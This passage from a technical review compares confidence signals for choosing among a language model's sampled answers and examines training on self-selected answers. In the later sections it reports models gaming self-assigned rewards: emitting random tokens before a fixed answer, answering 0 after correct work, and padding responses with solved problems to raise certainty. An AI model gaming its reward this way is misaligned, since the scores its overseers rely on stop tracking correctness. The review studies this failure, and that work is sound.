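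DeepConf can save computation by stopping a response partway through. It completes 16 responses to a question, uses the lowest-confidence window in each to set a threshold, and stops any later response whose confidence falls below it. It also stops sampling once one answer has 95 percent of the weighted vote. On the 2025 AIME contest, GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7 percent fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete responses, and accuracy rose from 97.1 to 97.9 percent.

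Some of DeepConf's token savings come from stopping once the samples agree, which a plain vote could also do. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 contest, a full vote of 512 samples used 200 million tokens. Abandoning low-confidence responses cut this to 140 million, and stopping at 95 percent agreement cut it further, to 66 million. Comparing DeepConf with the full vote therefore exaggerates how much the confidence signal saves.

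### When the filter discards the right samples

Suppose $n_c$ samples are correct and $n_w$ samples give the leading wrong answer. If a filter keeps a share $a_c$ of the first group and a share $a_w$ of the second, the correct answer gets more votes than the leading wrong answer when $a_c/a_w > n_w/n_c$. The two shares are one point on the ROC curve, so a filter that keeps few samples depends on the part of that curve near the origin, as best-of-N does.

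Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 60 of 100 samples and one wrong answer in the other 40, but is more confident when it is wrong. A vote over all 100 samples returns the correct answer. If the filter keeps only the ten most confident samples, three might be correct and seven wrong, so the vote would return the wrong answer. If the correct answer instead appears in only five samples and none of them is in the top ten, the filter removes it and no later step can recover it.

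Fu and colleagues found that filtering samples by confidence could raise or lower accuracy substantially. Keeping only the top 10 percent by average confidence raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2025 HMMT contest from 69.6 to 84.3 percent, but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9 to 80.3 percent. The contest has 30 problems, so each change amounts to about four problems. When they scored each sample by its least confident window, the filter beat the best plain vote in 12 of 20 combinations and lost to it in the other eight. Keeping 90 percent of the samples was safer but gained only 0.17 points on average.

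No single cut-off suits every set of questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, tried every percentage for Qwen3-8B and found that the best share of samples to keep on five benchmarks was 6, 9, 36, 42 and 96 percent. Their method, DistriVoting, chooses the cut-off separately for each question. It assumes that the confidence scores are a mixture of two normal distributions and estimates both from the samples:

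$$p(x) = \pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the two groups. DistriVoting treats the group with the higher mean as probably correct and the other as probably wrong. Because the groups overlap, it adds a second filter. It takes a vote among the low-confidence samples, giving more weight to lower confidence, to identify the answer most likely to be wrong. If the high-confidence group's vote gives a different answer, the method deletes every sample in that group that gives the suspect answer and fits the mixture again. Finally, it divides the remaining samples into ten confidence ranges, picks a winning answer in each, and takes a weighted vote among the winners.

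The table shows average accuracy over GPQA Diamond and four contests with 128 samples per question.

| Rule | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 73.09% | 73.85% |
| Weighted vote | 73.30% | 74.07% |
| Weighted vote of the top half | 74.75% | 75.22% |
| Weighted vote after the mixture filter | 76.64% | 75.79% |
| Full DistriVoting | 76.95% | 75.99% |

Most of the gain comes from the adaptive cut-off. The rejection step and the vote by ranges together add 0.2 or 0.3 points. The method needs enough samples to estimate two distributions. With 8 samples it was no better than keeping the top half, while with 256 it was 2.7 points better for the DeepSeek model.

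DistriVoting reduces the harm from a badly chosen cut-off, but it doesn't protect correct samples that have low confidence, because it always assumes that the more confident group is correct. If a model is more confident in a wrong answer, the mixture filter keeps the wrong samples, and the rejection step may then remove the remaining samples with the correct answer. The filter also labeled only about 60 percent of the DeepSeek model's samples correctly as right or wrong. Since 69 percent of all samples were right, labeling every sample right would have been more accurate. The filter still helps because 78 percent of the samples it keeps are correct.

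### How often can the vote be corrected at all?

A change in average accuracy combines two opposite effects. Ma and Zhang count them separately. A rescue replaces a wrong majority answer with the right one, and a regression replaces a right one with a wrong one. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions among $N$ questions, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{R - D}{N}$$

Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. When the vote is right 80 percent of the time, there are four chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one for every chance to correct a wrong one, so even a fairly good signal can lower accuracy if it overrides the vote too readily.

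Selecting among the samples can also correct only some wrong votes. In Ma and Zhang's tests, the correct answer was among the 16 samples for only 43 percent of the questions the vote got wrong. Correcting the rest requires a new answer, so they generated eight more answers per question and overrode the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Some came from further reasoning by the same model, and others from running programs it wrote to compute the answer.

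| Source of the eight answers | Number that must agree | Votes overridden | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further reasoning | 5 | 1.0% | +0.74 |
| Further reasoning | 6 | 0.1% | +0.15 |
| Further reasoning | 7 or 8 | 0% | 0 |
| Executed programs | 5 | 5.0% | +2.15 |
| Executed programs | 6 | 3.9% | +2.59 |
| Executed programs | 7 | 3.3% | +2.52 |
| Executed programs | 8 | 1.8% | +1.70 |

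Further reasoning rarely changed the vote, which is what repeated sampling from the same distribution should produce.

The programs made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases when five had to agree. Requiring six to agree removed all the regressions and reduced rescues by only 0.22 per 100 cases. These rates come from few questions, and the unanimous programs overrode the vote on just eight different questions. The programs often gave no usable answer, and in two thirds of the cases where the vote was wrong, there were too few usable answers for all eight programs to agree.

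Running the programs seems to matter more than writing them. In an earlier test with GPT-OSS-20B, Ma and Zhang took one set of programs and either ran them or asked the model to predict their output. Running them overrode 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions overrode none. Those 15 votes came from only five questions, but the result suggests that the useful information came from executing the programs, which makes an executed program partly an outside check.

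A second, more accurate model also corrected up to 9 votes per 100 cases. But no combination of two models was clearly more accurate than a majority vote using the better model alone.

### A method that reports gains from the model's own evidence

*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its method compares the two most common answers among 24 ordinary samples and collects two more kinds of evidence from the same model. In a framed attempt, the model first states in a sentence what the question is asking and then solves it. In a guided attempt, the prompt presents as a hypothesis an interpretation of the question that one of the answers relies on, and the model solves the question again.

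If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the ordinary votes for the first and second answers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the framed ones, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the guided ones, the score is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f\log\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g\log\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}$$

The factors $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of framed and guided attempts that end in either of the two answers, so each set of attempts counts for less when more of them end in other answers. The second answer replaces the first if $\Delta$ is positive.

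In one of the paper's examples, the leading answer has 18 ordinary votes and the second has 4, which contributes −1.34 to the total. The framed attempts favor the second answer by 13 to 8, which contributes 0.39 if there were 24 of them. All four guided attempts also favor it, which adds 1.61. The total is 0.66, so the second answer wins. The four guided attempts outweigh a lead of 14 ordinary votes, but they are also the most open to suggestion, because their prompt contains a hypothesis that the model may simply follow.

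Cai and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K, high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, and MATH-500.

| Model | Overrides | Rescues | Regressions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Phi-4 | 35 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 168 | 78 | 35 | 43 |

Each of the three models answered 2,089 questions, so the combined net gain of 43 correct answers is about 0.7 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from the weakest model. The other two had 30 rescues and 17 regressions between them. If rescues and regressions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time.

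### Why the two findings differ

The results are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Further reasoning in Ma and Zhang's study raised accuracy by 0.74 points at the loosest setting, about the same as ARBITER's 0.7. When the majority vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the five most common answers in 46 percent of cases (393 of 854) in Cai and colleagues' data and 43 percent in Ma and Zhang's. These rates are close, so a lack of correct answers among the samples doesn't explain why the results are described differently.

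The methods differ in when they override the majority vote. Ma and Zhang's rule requires at least five of eight new answers to agree, however close the original vote was. ARBITER's score includes the original margin, so it needs little evidence to overturn a vote of 10 to 9. ARBITER overrode 2.7 percent of votes, compared with 1.0 percent for further reasoning, and it made more regressions for each rescue than the programs did.

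Ma and Zhang also drew their extra reasoning with the original prompt, while ARBITER changes the prompt and so can change which answer the model favors. Cai and colleagues have some evidence that this matters, though they checked it on only one of their three benchmarks, GSM8K. Raising the number of ordinary samples from 24 to 56, roughly as many solutions as ARBITER uses, left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the other two models' accuracy by 0.15 and 0.38 points. A result from Ma and Zhang on GPQA Diamond points the same way. They showed a model the competing answers before it solved the question again. When its new solutions were unanimous for a different answer, all 13 overrides were rescues, though several of the 13 may come from the same question.

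Changing the prompt does not always help, however. Cai and colleagues report many failed attempts before ARBITER, mostly with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Asking the model to review its solutions lowered accuracy from 94.69 to 93.10 percent. Having it judge summaries of the competing answers led to 7 rescues and 29 regressions. Because they tried so many methods on the same test questions, ARBITER's success on those questions could be partly due to luck, but that model and benchmark account for only 4 of the 43 net gains.

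The two studies also used different models and questions. Ma and Zhang gave recent contest problems to models that reason at length, while ARBITER's largest gains came from a 2024 model that doesn't. A reasoning model may already have considered other readings of a question within each sample, so a prompt that suggests one may add less, but neither study tested this.

ARBITER is also more limited than an executed program, because it can only choose between the two leading answers. The correct answer was in second place in 273 of the 854 cases where the majority vote was wrong, so ARBITER could not have corrected about two thirds of the errors, however good the evidence was.

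## How do the four signals compare on the same samples?

A fair comparison computes several signals for the same responses. If a probe is tested on one model and stated confidence on another, the results don't show which signal is better, because the models and questions differ. Few studies compute several signals for the same responses, and most of those rank answers to different questions, so they don't test selection among answers to the same question.

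### Similar calibration, different resolution

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals across questions. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions, and fixed their hypotheses and pass rules beforehand. Behavioral confidence was how much ten samples agreed. Verbal confidence was one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". For internal confidence, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the ten samples would disagree. The probe runs before the model writes an answer, so it gives every sample of a question the same score and can't be used to choose among them.

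Ghosh and colleagues found nearly equal calibration errors of 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. One reason is that they had first rescaled the signals to fit each model and set of questions. They had predicted that agreement would have the lowest error and verbal confidence the highest.

The signals differed much more in resolution, which measures how far a signal separates answers into groups with different accuracy. To compute it, sort $N$ answers into groups by confidence. If group $k$ has $n_k$ answers and accuracy $a_k$, and overall accuracy is $a$, then

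$$\text{resolution} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(a_k - a)^2$$

Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time. If it always states a confidence of 0.4, its calibration is perfect and its resolution is zero. If it instead states 0.8 for half of its answers, of which 70 percent are right, and 0.2 for the other half, of which 10 percent are right, each stated confidence is off by 0.1, but the resolution is 0.09 out of a maximum of 0.24. The Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.16, so the second set of confidences is better overall despite its worse calibration.

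The three signals were all available for 842 test questions.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration, but it had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of verbal confidence. It also took about ten times as much computation. Some of the resolution probably reflects differences between models and subjects. The 842 questions come from ten combinations of the two, and a score that only identified the combination would also have some resolution.

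Verbal confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. When the models gave a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, the numbers and labels had a rank correlation of only 0.13, and about 87 percent of the numbers were 90 or higher. In a third version, the models gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and could pass on a question. They passed on 27 percent of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

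### Stated confidence and agreement with more samples

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. It found that stated confidence was slightly better than agreement at separating questions where the majority answer is right from those where it is wrong. Agreement is the share of samples that give the majority answer. Stated confidence is the average confidence the model states across those samples, and the combined score is the average of the two signals.

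| Subject and number of samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics, 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Science and technology, 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| Science and technology, 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other, 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Humanities and other, 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples had a higher AUROC than either signal alone with eight. This may be partly because agreement between two samples can only be 50 or 100 percent, so most questions tie, and stated confidence can break the ties. With more samples, the two signals rank questions more similarly and combining them adds less. The exact weights make little difference as long as both signals contribute to the score.

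The average ranking reverses on some benchmarks. With eight samples, agreement was clearly better on the AIME contests (0.900 compared with 0.817) and on law questions (0.668 compared with 0.594).

Stated confidence leads here, whereas agreement leads in the results from Ghosh and colleagues. The difference could come from the models, since only one of the studies used reasoning models, or from the measurement, since averaging a number over several samples gives a finer score than one of five labels. Neither study tests using these signals to choose among samples. The combined score applies to the majority answer, so a system could use it to decide whether to accept that answer or draw more samples.

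### How a user's reply changes the order

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured four signals from Qwen2.5-7B before and after a user disagreed with its answers to 200 short factual questions. The user challenged each answer and proposed a plausible wrong one, and the model then answered again. The table uses the 195 questions for which the model's stated confidence was readable both times. The AUROCs compare answers to different questions.

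| Signal | Before the reply | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Stated confidence went from nearly useless to second best, while token probabilities dropped from a tie for first to last. Token probabilities probably became less useful because the conversation now contained both the model's first answer and the user's, which made either one easy to repeat. Even when the user only asked the model to answer again, token probabilities rose but accuracy did not. Tran had trained the probe on first answers and left it unchanged, and after the challenge its score rose on answers that stayed wrong. P(True) remained useful because it fell by 0.85 on average when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

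The AUROC for stated confidence improved, but the confidence itself was still much too low. It fell from an average of 0.28 to 0.10, while the model's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44. Most of the study is exploratory, and the exact pattern did not carry over to other models, although their signals also moved in different directions. The study is still a reason to be cautious about methods that show a model competing answers before scoring them, because those answers could change the scores too.

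Stated confidence is also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones in other small models. For Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports AUROCs across questions of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for token entropy and 0.805 for a probe. Larger models can do far better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model's stated confidence reached 0.956 on 99 factual questions, compared with 0.920 for P(True). But the model got only about nine of those questions wrong, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

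### The prompt and the metric can change the winner

Whether token probabilities or stated confidence works better can also depend on the prompt used to compute the probabilities, even when the answers are the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open-weight models on four sets of questions and kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed. They changed only the prompt that preceded the answer when they computed its token probabilities. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence stayed at 0.702, between the two. The better signal clearly changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

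The second figure is more relevant to choosing among samples, because a system normally records the probabilities while the model writes its answer. But these comparisons are also across questions.

Which signal does better also depends on the metric. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated more strongly with correctness than stated confidence did (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.21). But stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep and which to drop, with an average error of 0.30 compared with 0.44 for agreement. Fifty questions are too few to be sure of either difference.

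### Comparisons within one question

The factual-question experiment by Xi and colleagues is the most direct test of three of the four signals as selectors. The probe and answer frequency performed about equally, and stated confidence came last on both models. Its within-question AUROC was 0.596 for Qwen3-14B and 0.544 for Ministral-3-8B, over about 1,000 mixed questions each.

Xi and colleagues then trained a model to state the probe's score as its own confidence. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question, a plain vote was right 78.6 percent of the time. Weighting the vote by stated confidence raised this to 79.1 percent, while choosing the most confident sample instead of voting lowered it to 77.8 percent. Coverage was 87.2 percent.

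Kim and Kang also inserted answers into the prompt and asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct. Stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one to the same question, and it favored the models' own wrong answers. This test is harder than comparing ordinary samples, some of which are implausible.

Xi and colleagues did not include token probabilities in their comparison, but Zhou and colleagues compared four scores based on them. In all 60 combinations of score, model and benchmark, the scores separated correct from incorrect answers better across questions than among samples for the same question, although the difference was statistically clear in only 34. The best score depended on the subject. Self-certainty and the logit gap worked better for choosing samples on AIME problems than on GPQA Diamond, while the reverse was true of entropy and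 the top token's log-probability.

### When retrieved text raises confidence

Search agents are language models that look up documents over many steps before answering. Each search result becomes part of the context, the text from which the model computes its next token. Suppose an agent has to name an architect, and a page it found mentions Denys Lasdun. Once the model writes "Denys", "Lasdun" is almost certain to come next because the model is copying the name from the page. The probability would be just as high if Lasdun were the wrong architect.

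Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, call this copy inflation. In samples from one agent, tokens that also appeared in the retrieved documents had log-probabilities 0.50 higher on average than other tokens, which makes them about 1.6 times as probable. These tokens made up 93 percent of the typical sample. That figure overstates copying, because the test counts any token found anywhere in the documents, including common words. But the difference in probability remained when the researchers excluded common words.

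When the probabilities of the same answers were recomputed without the documents, copied tokens lost 0.221 in log-probability and other tokens lost 0.106. The documents had therefore raised confidence, more for copied text than for other text. When nearly every token is copied, all samples for a question get similar scores, so weighting the vote has little effect.

Leaving out the copied tokens made the scores vary more among samples for the same question in eight of ten tests, but made them worse at separating right samples from wrong ones in nine of the ten. The copied names and dates evidently provided much of the useful information as well as the inflation.

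Kook and colleagues propose weighting each sample by its overlap with the documents the agent retrieved. If $P$ is the set of words in the final answer and its explanation, and $d$ is the set of words in one document, the weight is

$$\max_d \frac{|P \cap d|}{|P|}$$

The weight is the share of the answer's words, excluding common ones, that appear in the best-matching document. Since the documents come from a search tool, the weight is partly an outside check rather than one of the model's own signals.

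The researchers drew eight samples per question from each of five models and compared the vote weights within each question. Token confidence is the confidence of a sample's least confident window of tokens, a measure taken from DeepConf. Stated confidence is the number from 0 to 100 that the model gave when asked after each answer. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Benchmark | Single sample | Plain vote | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Document overlap | Coverage |
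|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.3% | 70.4% | 71.4% | 72.1% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| BrowseComp | 38.8% | 49.6% | 51.7% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| GAIA | 73.4% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| FRAMES | 84.6% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Document overlap was never worse than token confidence in any of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Stated confidence beat token confidence in 11 combinations and lost in 7, and it beat document overlap in 4. Stated confidence was most useful on BrowseComp, where agents search the open web, and slightly harmful on FRAMES, where a single sample is usually right. Combining stated confidence with document overlap improved on overlap alone in 9 combinations, but the researchers chose the weights using the same questions they tested on, which inflates the improvement.

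In a test with one agent on BrowseComp-Plus, voting was also more accurate than picking one sample. The sample with the highest token confidence was right 60.7 percent of the time, barely better than a random pick at 59.2 percent, while a vote weighted by the same scores was right 70.0 percent of the time. With document overlap as the signal, the sample with the highest overlap was right 69.3 percent of the time and the vote 74.0 percent.

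### Well-grounded but wrong

An answer can match its sources closely and still be wrong. In the main test with that agent, 616 questions had at least one correct sample. The vote weighted by document overlap missed 26 of them. In 24 of the 26, a wrong sample had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Kook and colleagues call these answers "well-grounded but wrong".

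One question asked what color shirt a missing child was wearing, according to a police description from 2018. The child had gone missing several times, so there were several descriptions. The correct sample answered "red" and had an overlap of 0.109. Six wrong samples quoted at length from reports about the same child and had overlaps between 0.142 and 0.209. The overlap showed that their words came from relevant documents, but not that those documents described the right incident.

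Overlap is also less informative when answers are short. When answers were limited to a name, the weighted vote did no better than one using token confidence. False documents planted in the search results would raise the score of any sample that copied them.

### The four signals side by side

These studies don't support a single ranking of the four signals, because the order changes with the model, the prompt and the task, and no study here compares all four on samples from the same questions. The practical differences between the signals are more stable.

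| Signal | Access | Extra cost | Correctness labels | Open-ended outputs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Text | None beyond the samples | None | Only with a way to judge whether texts match | Returns an error that many samples share |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities, sometimes for the whole vocabulary | Almost none | None | Yes | Predictable or copied text scores high even if it is wrong |
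| Stated confidence and P(True) | Text; for P(True), also the probabilities of "True" and "False" | A few tokens or one short call per sample | None, unless a developer trains or rescales the score | Yes | Many ties for stated confidence; both can endorse an answer the model has just argued for |
| Activation-based score | Hidden states | Training a probe, then very little per sample | Needed for most probes | Yes, if there are labels for similar outputs | Can detect easy questions or writing style instead of correctness |

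## What happens when self-selected answers become training data?

Selecting among a model's samples doesn't change the model. If the selector returns 80 dollars for the coat, the model will still give 80 and 75 with the same probabilities as before. Training on the selected answers changes those probabilities, so one wrong selection can make later wrong selections more likely.

### The training loop

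Most studies use reinforcement learning, with a score from the model itself in place of a check against known answers:

1. The model draws several responses to each question in a batch.
2. A program scores them. With a majority reward, a response gets 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. With a certainty reward, it gets its self-certainty or its negative entropy.
3. The program subtracts the average score for that question from each response's score.
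4. An update to the model's parameters makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.
5. The updated model draws new responses, and the program scores them in the same way.

On the coat question, the three responses that end in 80 score 1 and the two that end in 75 score 0. Subtracting the average of 0.6 gives the wrong responses +0.4 and the correct ones −0.6, so the update pushes the model toward the wrong price. The training for stated confidence avoids this because it checks answers against known correct ones.

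In a simpler version, the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the selected responses, usually for only one or a few rounds.

### What repeated selection does to one question

A toy model shows how the loop can help at first and then do harm. Suppose a system draws answers in pairs, keeps a pair only if the two answers match, and trains the model until its answers have the same proportions as the kept ones. An answer with probability $p_a$ makes up a matching pair with probability $p_a^2$, so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one:

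$$p_a' = \frac{p_a^2}{\sum_b p_b^2}$$

At the start, the model gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the correct answer 30 percent of the time, and each of three other wrong answers 10 percent of the time.

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| 2 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% | under 1% |
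| 4 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |

In the first round, the rare answers lose 19 points and both leading answers gain. After that, the top answer, which is wrong, can gain only if the correct one loses. A developer who tested the model after one round would see an improvement, even though training had already made the wrong answer more likely.

Real training need not follow this rule. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives a different one for the majority reward. If training ran to its optimum with the reward held fixed, it would multiply the majority answer's probability by a constant, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. With a constant of 2, the correct answer in the example would drop from 30 to 21 percent without rising first. The paper also proves that the majority answer's probability approaches 100 percent, whether the answer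 is right or wrong, if it stays the majority answer and every update makes it more likely.

Under either rule, accuracy on a whole benchmark would approach, but not exceed, what the starting model would score by always giving its most common answer to each question. Some trained models have exceeded their original majority-vote accuracy, and others have fallen almost to zero. Neither result is possible if training on a question only sharpens the model's answers to that question, so training on some questions must also change the answers to others.

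### Gains without correct answers

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, a training method that uses self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with seven responses per problem, and compared self-certainty with two other rewards by training on the same problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
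|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding majority answers worked almost as well on mathematics as rewarding known correct answers. Rewarding self-certainty produced slightly smaller gains on mathematics but larger ones on the two code benchmarks. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K. Before training, it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so most of that gain probably came from arithmetic it could already do.

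Entropy minimization rewards responses with low average entropy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2025) with the first study of it for language models after pretraining. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to six models with up to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. For every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained on the test questions, without the answers. They also trained each model with a reward only for putting the answer in the required format.

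The format reward raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and the entropy reward raised it by 5.7. About half of the entropy reward's gain could therefore have come from format alone. The entropy reward did better in 25 of the 30 combinations.

Another comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at an average of 50.2 percent. The entropy reward raised this to 57.7 percent, the majority reward to 55.9 and self-certainty to 55.5. Rewards assigned by coin flip raised it to 52.8 percent, as did the format reward. Entropy's lead over the other two confidence rewards comes mostly from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions across its two versions.

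*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest gains. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions it has to answer. For each question, the method takes a majority vote over 64 responses and trains on 32 of those responses. The table shows single-sample accuracy before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
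| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

A single sample from the untrained model is an easy baseline for a method that draws so many. For Llama, the trained model's 63.7 percent is close to the 63.4 percent that Kang and colleagues got on MATH from a plain vote of 64 samples, without training. The test sets and settings differ, but training may have done little more than let the model match the vote's accuracy with a single response. But the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 83.4 percent of MATH-500 correctly with one sample, well above the 66.4 percent from a vote of 64 samples from the untrained model.

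### Accuracy rises, then falls

Longer training often reverses the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the majority reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, drawing 32 responses to each problem. On separate contest problems, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. For two of the training sets, that peak matched the accuracy reached by training with known answers.

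On DAPO, the third and hardest set (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with known answers kept improving the model. The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model responded to almost every problem with nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

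*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of responses that got full reward after Qwen2.5-3B had been trained for 846 updates with the majority reward. In one, the model calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel and again answered 0.

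*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise and fall when training three small Qwen models with certainty rewards, namely self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. The paper also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH-500 responses by whether the answer was correct and in the required format.

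| Updates | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The early gain of 28 well-formatted right answers came entirely from format, since the total number of right answers fell by two. By update 40 the model had lost another 28. (The paper's text puts the last total at 235, but its own counts add up to 261.)

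He and colleagues tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B and varied four training settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. But accuracy kept rising for Qwen2.5-Math in the *No Free Lunch* experiments, and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output stayed stable throughout its run in He and colleagues' study.

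### Why the reward stops tracking correctness

Before training, researchers can measure how well a score separates right responses from wrong ones among those the model normally writes. Training then makes any response with an above-average score more likely, whatever the reason for the score. If an easy change to a response raises its score without making the answer right, responses with that change become more common. Best-of-N can also select wrong samples with extreme scores, but it can only choose from what the model already writes.

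The easiest way for a model to raise its reward depends on the reward formula. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, which is highly predictable. Self-certainty and the majority reward also failed, but more slowly.

Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the trained model learned to add a second, already solved problem after its answer, which raised the response's average certainty. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen during the run in which they updated the scoring model along with the trained one.

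Whether training stays stable also depends on the number of problems. He and colleagues ran 600 updates on random subsets of DAPO. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a small set, the model soon gives the same answer each time it attempts a problem. All responses to that problem then get the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves no training signal.

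Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation. In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers and its own parameter, and all the problems share one more parameter, which pushes every answer in the same direction. A problem's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared one collects signal from all of them. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, and the shared push has more time to grow. Collapse begins at about

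$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

problems, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared push, $\delta$ is the size of the random imbalance that starts it, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving $\lambda$ roughly quadruples the number of problems that training can safely use. With three samples per vote, the model predicts no collapse if the favored answer to every problem already has a probability above 79 percent.

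Ding tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. Predictions for individual runs were less reliable. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model.

### Does the model learn anything new?

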